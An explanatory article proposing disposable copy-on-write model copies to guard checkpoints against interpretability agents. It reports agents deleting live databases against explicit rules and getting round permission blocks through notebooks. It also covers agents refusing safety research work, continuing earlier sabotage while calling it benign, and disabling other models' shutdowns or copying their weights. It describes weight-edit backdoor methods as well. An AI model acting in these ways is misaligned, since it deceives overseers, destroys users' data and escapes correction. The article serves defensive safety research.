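# Disposable copy-on-write model copies as protection against tampering by AI interpretability agents

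## What do interpretability agents do to the models they study?

Disposable copy-on-write model copies are a proposed safeguard for research in which AI systems experiment on the internals of language models. Each experiment runs on its own throwaway copy of the model, and the AI system can't access the original. The safeguard was proposed because software agents have fairly recently begun doing work that interpretability researchers used to do by hand, and some of that work changes the model.

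A language model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights stay the same between questions. As the model processes an input, it also computes activations, temporary values that pass from layer to layer and matter only for that input. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, usually split over several files. The production checkpoint is the one a developer loads to serve users, so changing it affects every user the next time the model loads.

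Interpretability research tries to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. This is hard because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field). What it learned has to be discovered by experiment. An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans and runs such experiments itself, through tools or code.

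### Temporary and lasting changes

In some experiments, the agent only records activations while the model processes text and looks for patterns in them. Other experiments interfere with the model. In an ablation, the agent switches off or replaces a part of the model and checks what stops working. Activation patching is similar, but the replacement value comes from a run on a different input. *MURANO* (2026) describes a software library that provides recording, patching, ablation and steering as ready-made operations, so an agent needs little code for any of them.

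Steering means adding to or altering activations during a run to change behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that drops its advice as soon as a patient objects. The researcher writes pairs of inputs, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the unwanted, records the activations for each at a chosen layer, and averages the differences to get a vector *v*. At every generation step, the activation *h* at that layer becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Removing the addition returns the model to exactly its previous state.

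A weight edit changes the model's stored numbers and lasts until someone undoes it. In the review's example, an imagined web service has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The service gives away an administrator's password whenever a secret prefix comes before the question. ROME, a method for rewriting single associations in a model, finds the layer that does most to produce the password, then adds a correction Δ*W* to one weight matrix *W* in that layer. The correction has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. After the edit, the trigger no longer works. Barez and colleagues add that editing methods can plant false information as well as remove it, and that more precise edits are more likely to go unnoticed.

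An agent's edits can be tiny. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) had language-model agents repair a flaw in a physics model with 3.3 million weights. One agent's edit had only 142 free parameters and removed about 94% of the faulty response.

### One session, step by step

Seer, a small open library for researchers who work with interpretability agents, shows what a session looks like in practice. It runs as follows.

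1. The researcher writes a configuration that names the model, the type of GPU and the software packages, and describes the task in plain language.
2. Seer starts a sandbox, a separate computing environment, on a GPU rented from the cloud provider Modal. This takes about 30 seconds.
3. The model's files download to a storage volume, which keeps them for later runs, and the sandbox loads the weights into memory.
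4. A notebook opens in the sandbox. A notebook is a document that holds code, output and notes together and keeps loaded data alive between one piece of code and the next. The agent runs on the researcher's own computer and works on the notebook from there.
5. The agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises.
6. The notebook and its results go continually to an output folder on the researcher's computer.
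7. The sandbox shuts down when the script ends, typically after 10 to 60 minutes.

One worked example uses a version of Google's Gemma 2 model trained to assume that its user is female. The agent is not told this. Without changing the model's weights, it can extract activations for a neutral text and a biased one, subtract one from the other, and add the difference back during generation to test whether it causes the behaviour.

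Only the fifth step can change the model's weights. Downloading writes a new copy of the files without altering the weights, and the configuration, notebook connection and shutdown do not alter them either. In the ordinary type of sandbox, however, the agent can "run arbitrary code", according to Seer's documentation, so it could follow a steering test with code that assigns new values to the weights in memory. Those edits disappear with the sandbox unless the agent also writes them to disk, in which case they last as long as the disk does. The permissions on the cached model files therefore matter, as do any credentials the sandbox holds. Restoring a saved snapshot of the sandbox, which Seer also supports, would bring edited files back in a later session.

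In a more restrictive type of sandbox, the agent can call only the functions that the researcher has exposed, such as one that returns a numerical representation of a text. The agent has no notebook on the GPU, so it can change weights only if one of those functions does so.

Restrictions placed on the agent itself are weaker than they look. *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of several months' work with such agents, describes agents that were blocked by permissions when they tried to install software, and then installed it through the notebook, where the block did not apply. The agents were finding another way to finish their task, and nothing in the episode suggests malice. Goodfire advises sandboxing or custom security checks because of such workarounds.

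The models in these examples come from a public repository, so a researcher can recover from a botched edit by downloading the model again. A laboratory that runs a similar agent on its own checkpoints risks a greater loss.

### How far the agents have come

Earlier automation followed a fixed procedure. One language model read texts that strongly activated a feature and guessed what the feature stood for. A second model used the guess to predict activations on new text, and the guess was scored by how well those predictions matched the actual activations. According to a review by Barez and colleagues, newer agents choose their own analysis tools, including model editing, and apply them in whatever order suits the question. The review gives a hypothetical example of an agent investigating whether a model has a hidden gender bias. Without human involvement, the agent checks whether the activations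 carry gender information, builds a steering vector from what it finds, and tests whether the model uses that direction.

Existing agents already do parts of interpretability research. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a supervisor with two subordinate agents, one to find features that matter for a topic and one to refine the explanation of each. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the refining model, a refined explanation outranked the one-shot original for about 79% of 300 features. This figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because up to four refined candidates compete with a single original. If four candidates were only as good as the original, one of them would still outrank it 80% of the time by chance. Goodfire's agent, Scribe, independently rediscovered a feature in a genomics model that the company's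 researchers had already described in a preprint. It also found a way to reduce unwanted memorization in an image model by pruning weights. By September 2026 there was also a benchmark, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), for agents that do this research autonomously.

According to the review, an automated pipeline can repeat one systematic error across everything it analyses, and its reports can look rigorous while being incomplete. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability low on robustness to deception and want human experts to check a random sample of its explanations, such as 5%. They add that it is unclear how much, if at all, access to a model's internals helps these agents. Goodfire already has a version of its agent that runs several experiments at a time without supervision, and the company reports that human checking is the main bottleneck. Nobody will be watching most of these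 sessions while they run, so the original model needs protection that doesn't depend on an observer.

### Four kinds of harm

An agent with this much access could do damage in four ways, and they call for different defences.

The most ordinary problem is accidental overwriting of a shared checkpoint. An agent loads a model from a team's shared folder, edits it, and saves the result under the old name. Everyone who loads the model afterwards gets the edited version without knowing it. *BrainSurgery* (2026), which presents a tool for editing checkpoints and tests it with coding agents, warns that easier manipulation may lower the barrier to both unintended and harmful modifications. However, Goodfire found that agents working with scripts are often reluctant to edit existing files and instead create many near-duplicates with confusing names. If agents treat checkpoints the same way, the original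 survives, though somebody may later load the wrong file.

Deliberate tampering with the production checkpoint is rarer and much worse, because the change reaches users. The agent might do it to pursue its own aim, or because an outsider has misled it or taken control of it. The standard worry is a backdoor, since tests that lack the trigger will not reveal it. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues warn that direct access to weights could let users introduce intentional biases or weaken safeguards, but they note that their study demonstrates neither.

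Even if the original model is safe, an agent can spoil its results by corrupting the copy it is studying. Suppose it ablates a component by editing weights and forgets to restore them before measuring something else. The later measurements then describe an altered model that nobody uses. Goodfire recommends notebooks because the model loads once and stays in memory for the whole session, but the agent's changes stay in memory too, which makes this mistake easier. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's team design, both subordinate agents share one Python environment with persistent memory, so a leftover change could in principle pass from one agent to the other.

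Agents can also report false findings when the model copy is intact. Goodfire saw agents invent synthetic data when a bug blocked the real results, describe a mediocre score as "meaningful signal", and accept an impossible 100% accuracy as a breakthrough. Changing how models are copied would not prevent these reporting errors.

The remaining harm comes from dangerous material in the results themselves. People take an experiment's results out of the sandbox, including notebooks, steering vectors, code and sometimes edited weights. Any of these could carry a backdoor or a dangerous instruction to someone who trusts it.

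### The proposal

The laboratory keeps a verified checkpoint, the base, that no experiment can write to. Each experiment runs on a disposable instance, a model copy that shares the base's weights and makes private duplicates only of the pieces the agent changes ("copy-on-write"). The instance is deleted when the experiment ends. Its changes cannot reach the base or production, so an edit worth keeping has to be checked and approved through a separate process.

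Disposable copies are meant to prevent accidental overwriting and tampering with the production checkpoint. They give partial protection against a corrupted copy, because every experiment starts clean, but an agent can still lose track of its own edits during an experiment. They don't protect against harmful material in the results, which have to leave the sandbox for the experiment to be useful.

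No AI laboratory appears to have published such a design for its interpretability agents. A search of preprints found none, but it did not cover the laboratories' own websites, and a laboratory may well use a similar design without describing it. Seer's sandboxes resemble disposable instances because each starts for one script and ends with it, but the library describes them as a convenience for reproducible research and does not claim that they protect a checkpoint.

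The physics study is the closest published precedent. Its agents all ran Claude Opus 5.5. Each started in its own folder with a copy of the weights and could read and write only there. While a batch of agents worked, the folders of all other runs were unreadable. The agents could not run the model directly and had at most 50 queries to an evaluation tool. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues recorded the agents' commands and the files they opened, and searched those records before looking at any score. They had declared in advance that they would discard any run that went outside its folder.

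No agent opened another run's files, but the separation was not quite complete. Two agents listed the machine's processes and saw commands that other agents were running, and several used a second Python interpreter whose file accesses were not recorded. Unlike the proposal, the arrangement was meant to keep the runs independent so that they could be compared fairly, and each agent handed back its edited weights as the result of its work.

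## Could an agent damage or tamper with a model?

An agent that can write to a checkpoint can damage it. The risk depends on how often agents make destructive mistakes, whether they have the skill to alter a model unnoticed, and whether they would do so unasked. Evidence about mistakes comes from real incidents, evidence about skill mainly from one recent demonstration, and evidence about inclination from simulations, whose results vary a lot with the scenario.

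### Accidents with live data

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

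The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had run a destructive command that no one requested. This is weak evidence, since a model composes such explanations afterwards. The founder, Jer Crane, emphasized the systems around the agent more, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The access tokens also had such broad permissions that a mistake in a test environment could affect production.

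A case from September 2026 is closer to the proposal for disposable copies. A developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair some programs by working on copies, not the originals. One older copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, these pointed to the developer's live files, and the agent followed them while clearing out the copy. It deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with the stored history that could have restored them. The cleanup script's safeguard protected only the top level of each linked folder and not the folders nested inside, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The whole account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it deserves less confidence than the PocketOS case. It is still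 relevant because a copy-on-write instance also refers back to a shared original, and an agent can reach that original through the copy if the write protection has a gap.

Similar accidents go back at least to July 2025, when a Replit agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Fortune (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Code deleted the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website and its database. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up real systems and duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

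In both the Replit case and the September case, the agent destroyed live data despite an explicit rule protecting it. In all four cases, the agent was technically able to delete something it had no need to touch.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are, because the press reports the dramatic ones and no one counts the sessions that go well. None of the four involved a model's weights, and all were deletions, which people notice quickly. An overwritten checkpoint still loads and produces answers, so that kind of accident could go unnoticed for much longer and might never make the news.

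### The skill to plant hidden behaviour

Overwriting a model's file takes no skill. Planting a backdoor that ordinary tests miss is harder, but the edit can be very small. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research and Microsoft's AI Red Team implanted backdoors in three openly available models by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a layer. When a chosen piece of text appears, the edited model issues a command the attacker selected in advance. If the model is running as an agent, its tools carry out the command with the agent's permissions.

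In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer was enough to plant the hidden command. The command appeared in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The edit was less reliable in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, at 51% when the researchers fitted it on 23 examples and about 84% when they used 2,393. These rates come from the models' predictions on recorded sessions, so they may differ in live use.

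The edits barely changed scores on ordinary tests. Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen3.6-27B with two edited versions, with no trigger present, on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The figures are the share of problems solved in one attempt.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.466 |
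| Edited, trigger in the user's request | 0.575 | 0.654 | 0.420 |
| Edited, trigger met during the task | 0.604 | 0.658 | 0.420 |

The largest apparent drop is on Terminal-Bench, where the edited model solved 37 of 88 tasks instead of 41. With only one attempt per task, a gap that small could easily be chance. A tester who saw only the edited model's scores would have no reason to be suspicious. Inspecting the weights works better, and the paper tests that too.

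Zeng and colleagues credit the core idea of this attack to an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, which they say discovered it autonomously in February 2026. They also describe the discovery as "a targeted use" of the tool, which suggests that people had directed the agent to the problem. The human researchers then spent months formalising the method, testing it on several models and developing defences.

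Backdoors made by editing weights are not new. According to the paper, the company Mithril Security used a rank-one edit in 2023 to make an open model state one particular falsehood, and the model kept its normal benchmark scores. The agent's role in the invention is newer. The physics study described earlier had already shown that agents can make small, precise edits when given weights and a goal. Together, these results make it likely that a strong interpretability agent with write access could plant a backdoor if told to. Zeng and colleagues think the main danger inside a company that develops models is an insider who can write to the weights before deployment. An agent with that access would have the same opportunity.

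In all of this work, though, people wanted the edit. An agent that finds a way to plant a backdoor during security research has shown that it is skilled and follows instructions, but it might still never tamper with a model unasked. The skill matters even then, because a dishonest employee could order the agent to tamper, or an outsider could slip instructions into material that it reads. Judging whether the agent might tamper on its own initiative requires separate evidence.

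### Do agents sabotage research unasked?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for this directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models a simulated job as a research assistant inside Anthropic. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another model played the human users and made up the tools' responses.

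Each scenario combined a research goal, such as making a model less prone to self-preservation, with a type of work, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor. The researchers varied whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. In every scenario, the assistant could do the job badly, which would generally leave the model less changed or closer to the assistant's own values.

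Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some sessions, but people reviewed a subset of them and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused the work, especially when it would reduce a model's autonomy.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, reports on a later round with 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again, no model sabotaged the research unprompted, and the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused.

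AISI also gave each model the history of a session in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the work, then checked whether the model corrected the problem or continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as benign 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI doesn't know why.

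These sessions are artificial, but interpretability agents do inherit each other's work through saved notebooks and shared environments. A fresh disposable instance would remove altered weights, but not a misleading notebook that a researcher passed on to the next agent.

The absence of unprompted sabotage is encouraging but limited evidence. If the 297 scenarios count as independent trials, finding no cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and a busy laboratory could run thousands of sessions. The models may also behave better because they suspect a test. In the earlier round, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. In the later round, all four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. Souly and colleagues add that a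 model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, which a test like theirs could miss.

In an experiment at Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on three models that the company had trained to sabotage it and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. However, Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch a model that hides its intentions.

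Other simulations have found misconduct at high rates. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a model at a fictional company had to evaluate another model or manage the server files that held that model's weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown, and nobody told the first model to prevent that.

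All eight models in the study interfered at least some of the time, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They introduced errors into their answers, changed system settings to disable the shutdown, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. The highest rate was 99%. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two coding tools that people use for real work.

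This is the most relevant evidence that an agent might tamper unasked, since some of the scenarios put the agent in charge of another model's weights. Why the models behave this way is less clear. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the effect but found no significant difference when the peer was a human employee who might be fired. That result fits a general reluctance to cause a colleague's removal at least as well as it fits a special tendency to protect AI systems.

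Contrived scenarios can also exaggerate how often agents would misbehave in real work. *When does Claude sabotage code*, a research note on the older Claude Sonnet 4, reports frequent sabotage in scenarios with a stark conflict of goals. In more realistic settings, where the model learned only subtle facts about the company it was working for, its code was no worse for companies it disfavoured. Most interpretability experiments resemble the realistic settings, though an agent whose findings would lead to a model's retirement is closer to the contrived ones.

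Newer models may also behave differently. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks are a different kind of tampering from sabotaging research, because they target software that other people go on to use.

### Anthropic's estimates of the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) puts sabotage first among the threats from autonomous models, and claims that the company found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Its separate report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". According to passages quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, that report also found that the model had sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task and, in internal use, had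 aggressively collected authentication tokens. Anthropic attributed this to over-eagerness to finish the job. The motive hardly matters for the safety of a checkpoint, because an agent that gathers credentials to complete an experiment may end up with write access that nobody meant to give it.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed with the rating, but judged several supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

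In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In the best-known one, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic also said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. It therefore raised the estimate because it was less certain, not because it had discovered that the models had become saboteurs.

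*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary on the August report, explains how Anthropic reached its rating. The central premise is that current models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without leaving some sign that the company's monitoring would detect. If so, the lack of signs is evidence of safety. Several of the other claims would be weaker if this premise were wrong. The commentary finds many of the arguments hand-wavy.

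Two of Anthropic's arguments apply poorly to tampering with weights. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably attempt harm many times, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt, but tampering would take only one successful write to a production checkpoint. Anthropic also considers deliberately engineered misalignment unlikely, partly because the current training process makes it difficult to insert a capable backdoor that evades detection. Zeng and colleagues edited models after training, so this difficulty would not have stopped them. The commentary lists eight routes to catastrophe from the report, including undermining safety research, leaving backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of future models. Direct editing of a model's weights is not listed separately.

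### Why accidents may be reason enough

A laboratory can protect its checkpoints without first knowing whether agents are inclined to tamper with them. Even if no current agent would tamper on its own initiative, agents would still confuse a copy with the original, as Grigorev's did, or follow a link into live files. Denying an agent write access protects the original whether the agent is confused, over-eager or hostile. Written instructions give much less protection, as the Replit case showed.

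Ordinary backups are usually a cheaper way to deal with accidental deletions, provided the agent can't reach them, as an agent could at PocketOS. They help less when an agent silently overwrites a checkpoint, because nobody restores a file that seems fine. Making the original read-only prevents overwriting, but an agent that needs to edit weights then needs somewhere else to write. Giving every experiment a full copy of a large model takes a lot of storage, and copy-on-write avoids most of it.

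The risk of accidents alone therefore justifies keeping the original read-only, using private copies and checking the original's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A cryptographic signature, which shows who vouched for a fingerprint, is worth adding mainly if someone might deliberately replace both the file and its fingerprint.

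## Which experiments need to change the weights at all?

Many common interpretability methods never write to the weights, so they can run on a read-only original. A laboratory needs private, writable copies only for experiments that change the weights.

### Four levels of access

Any user can send a model prompts and read its answers. Interpretability experiments need more than that, and they fall into four levels.

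| Access | What the agent does | Typical experiments | Do the model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Records activations or inspects the stored weights | Finding features, checking whether activations carry gender information | No |
| 2. Altering a run | Replaces or adds to activations while the model processes an input | Ablation, activation patching, steering | No |
| 3. Editing weights | Overwrites chosen weights in memory or on disk | Rewriting an association with ROME, removing a backdoor | Yes, sometimes in a single matrix |
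| 4. Retraining | Runs a training procedure on new data | Fine-tuning, building a test model with a known flaw | Yes, usually everywhere |

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list and adds training supplementary models. One example is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that splits activations into features people can name. Training one changes only its own weights, so the studied model can stay read-only.

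An agent does not have to move to a higher level just because a model is large. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) read activations from models of up to 70 billion parameters, split over four GPUs, and steered those models, all without modifying any weights.

### When a weight edit and a run-time change are the same

The line between the second and third levels is partly a matter of bookkeeping, because some changes to activations have an exact equivalent in the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, and the agent wants to remove a direction *r* from the output *Wx*. Let *r* be a unit vector, meaning that its length is 1. The amount of the output that lies along *r* is the single number *r*ᵀ*Wx*, so the agent subtracts *r* times that number:

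*Wx* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*Wx*) = (*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*Wx*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Matrix multiplication gives the same result however the factors are grouped, so

(*I* − *rr*ᵀ)(*Wx*) = ((*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*W*)*x*

On the left, the layer runs with its original weights and the agent corrects the output. On the right, the agent has replaced *W* with (*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*W* and the layer runs normally. Both sides give the same output for every input.

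To illustrate both calculations, let *W* = [[2, 0], [1, 3]], where each inner bracket is a row, and let *x* = (1, 1) and *r* = (1, 0).

- At run time, *Wx* = (2, 4). The part along *r* is 2, and removing it leaves (0, 4).
- For the edit, *I* − *rr*ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], so the new matrix is [[0, 0], [1, 3]]. Multiplying it by *x* also gives (0, 4).

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* to build steering permanently into a model. They multiply *rr*ᵀ by a factor *a*, so that a value between 0 and 1 weakens the direction without removing it. With *a* = 0.5, the example gives (1, 4).

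Zhu and Khalili (2026) state in *WAQS* that a run-time change folds into a neighbouring linear layer exactly when it is affine, meaning it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix *M* and adds a fixed vector *c*. If the layer computes *Wx* + *b*, where the bias *b* is a constant vector, a change after the layer gives new weights *MW* and a new bias *Mb* + *c*. A change before the layer gives new weights *WM* and a new bias *b* + *Wc*.

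Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, so it changes only the bias. If the layer has no bias, somebody has to add one, because changing the matrix *W* isn't enough. A matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output, so no choice of *W* can add (0, 5) to every output. Glass and colleagues write that such an offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, but they are considering *W* alone, so their claim is consistent with this rule.

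### Where the equivalence fails

Some run-time changes are not affine. For example, an agent might steer only when an activation passes a threshold, and no fixed matrix and vector can reproduce that rule. Zhu and Khalili examine steering that follows the slope of a score for some concept, such as truthfulness. They prove that this steering folds into the weights only if the score is a polynomial of degree two or less, so more complicated scores need fresh computation at every step.

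Other changes apply at only one place in the text, whereas a weight edit acts on every token (a word or piece of a word) of every input. In the main example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher sets three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, at the last token only, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie". Setting neurons to a constant is an affine operation, so an edited matrix could do it, but it would do it at every token. Activation patching has the same problem, because its replacement values come from one particular run on another input.

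The layers of a language model also share a running total, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. If an agent edits one layer so that it no longer writes *r*, other layers can still add *r* to the stream. To remove *r* from the whole stream, Glass and colleagues edit every matrix that writes to it, including the one that converts tokens into vectors. Editing those matrices cannot reproduce a run-time change that removes *r* at only one depth, because the earlier layers would have to write *r* for some of the layers that read their output but not for others.

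### Simulating a weight edit

In the other direction the match is more complete. If an agent wants to test a correction Δ*W*, it can use the fact that

(*W* + Δ*W*)*x* = *Wx* + Δ*Wx*

The agent leaves *W* unchanged and adds Δ*Wx* to the layer's output during the run. This takes little memory and compute for a rank-one edit such as ROME's, because the agent only has to store the column *u* and the row *k*ᵀ and add (*k*ᵀ*x*)*u* to the output.

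Recent methods move between steering and weight editing. *Steer2Edit* (2026) presents a way to turn a steering vector into rank-one weight edits, component by component and without training. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses steering alone to edit a model's factual knowledge, which is usually done by editing weights.

An agent can therefore often test a small edit without write access to the model. Three kinds of work still require new weights.

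Experiments that study how training affects edited weights most clearly need a writable copy of the model. Glass and colleagues tested whether an edit survives later training by removing the direction behind refusals from five models and then fine-tuning every weight. The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, brought the rate back up to 61%, although on average across the study only about 0.4% of the edit was reversed. Reinforcement learning left the rate at 7%, but the two procedures used different data, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods.

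Large edits are also hard to simulate. If Δ*W* covers every matrix, storing it takes about as much space as a second model. A simpler change to the activations can approximate the effect, but according to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the match between general weight updates and activation changes is local and first-order, so it may not hold when the update is large. The paper's method nevertheless came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters.

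The last kind of experiment tests the checkpoint as a file. A laboratory can't use a simulated edit to find out whether an edited model still behaves as intended after compression to lower precision, or whether its serving software loads the file correctly.

### Many users on one model

If most experiments don't change the weights, many agents can share one loaded model. Human researchers can already share models this way through NNsight, a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded on its own machines.

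A researcher writes what looks like ordinary code for reading or changing a model's internals. NNsight records the code as an intervention graph instead of running it immediately. The graph lists which internal values to fetch, what to compute from them and where to put the results back. NDIF receives the graph, inserts those steps into the model's computation for that request, and returns the values the researcher marked for saving.

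NDIF keeps a single shared instance of each model. To isolate users from one another, it denies them direct access to the weights and checks each requested operation against a whitelist on the server. Users can still simulate weight edits as described above, since the added computation runs only within their own request. Sharing also saves time because the model is already loaded, whereas loading time on a private cluster grows almost in proportion to the model's size. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that remote execution was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

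NDIF's whitelist makes it possible for users to share one model instance. Anthropic's internal system Garçon lets researchers run arbitrary code inside the model's process, so each user needs a separate instance. Seer's ordinary sandbox also permits arbitrary code, so it would need separate instances too. Goodfire's agents got around rules by switching from a terminal to a notebook, but this wouldn't work on NDIF because it enforces its rules on the server.

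This separation is a design claim. The published evaluation measures speed and doesn't test whether a user could deliberately break the separation. Sharing a model also means that one failure can affect all its users. In a user study of *eDIF* (2025), a European service built on NNsight, participants valued running interventions remotely but ran into intermittent freezes and some errors. For a laboratory, the more serious limitation is that a shared instance can't serve agents that need to retrain the model or run code outside the whitelist.

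### Temporary changes that outlive their run

A run-time change is harmless to later experiments only if it ends with the run. In a notebook that keeps a model loaded for hours, the change can persist in at least three ways.

**A hook stays attached until it is removed.** A hook is a function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs, and it is the usual way to alter activations in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show PyTorch hook code next to code for their own library, NNsight. The PyTorch code attaches the hook, runs the model and then removes the hook. If the run crashes before the removal, or the agent forgets that step, every later run includes the intervention. The agent can prevent this by putting the removal in a block that executes even after an error. In NNsight, the intervention lasts only for a single trace.

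**The code alters a tensor in place.** A tensor is the array that holds activations or weights, and an in-place operation overwrites it instead of making a new one. Suppose an agent saves a layer's output as its baseline and then sets that output to zero in place. If the baseline is only a second name for the same memory, it becomes zero too. The comparison then shows no difference, and the agent may conclude that the layer's output doesn't matter. If the tensor belongs to the model's weights, a change meant to be temporary edits the model itself. The agent should clone a tensor, or make a separate copy of it, before saving or altering it. Comparing the weights in memory with a fingerprint taken at the start will catch an accidental edit.

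**A steered run leaves cached states behind.** When a model generates text, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the tokens it has already processed so that it does not have to compute them again. Desai and colleagues steer with this cache switched on. If an agent steers a model while it reads a long document, then switches the steering off and asks a question about the document using the stored states, the model will still draw on keys and values that the steering altered. To prevent this, each run can start with an empty cache, or the software can label cached states with the intervention as well as the text, so that a steered state never matches an unsteered request.

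The agent can quickly check for leftover changes by running a fixed prompt before and after the experiment and comparing the model's raw output scores, which should match apart from small rounding differences. The check can miss a change that affects only other inputs, or a cache that the test prompt does not use. Restarting the process, as happens with each new disposable instance, is safer.

### An agent that never holds the weights

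In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) built an agent that needs very little access. Its task was to work out what a model had learned in fine-tuning without seeing the training data. They used 33 fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts and one that had learned a preference for cats.

The researchers' own code read and changed the models' activations. It ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences between their activations at the first five tokens. It then translated the averaged differences into related words. It also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations as steering vectors while that model answered 20 ordinary prompts. The agent, based on GPT-5, received the words, the steered answers, and unsteered answers for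 comparison. It could then send a limited number of further prompts to both models.

With five prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, according to a grading model given the correct answers. With no prompts, it identified the purpose for 82%. An agent that had only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts reached 39%, even with 50 further prompts. The useful information came from activations, but the agent didn't need the weights or a way to run its own code on the model. With a budget of five prompts, a person can also read the full record.

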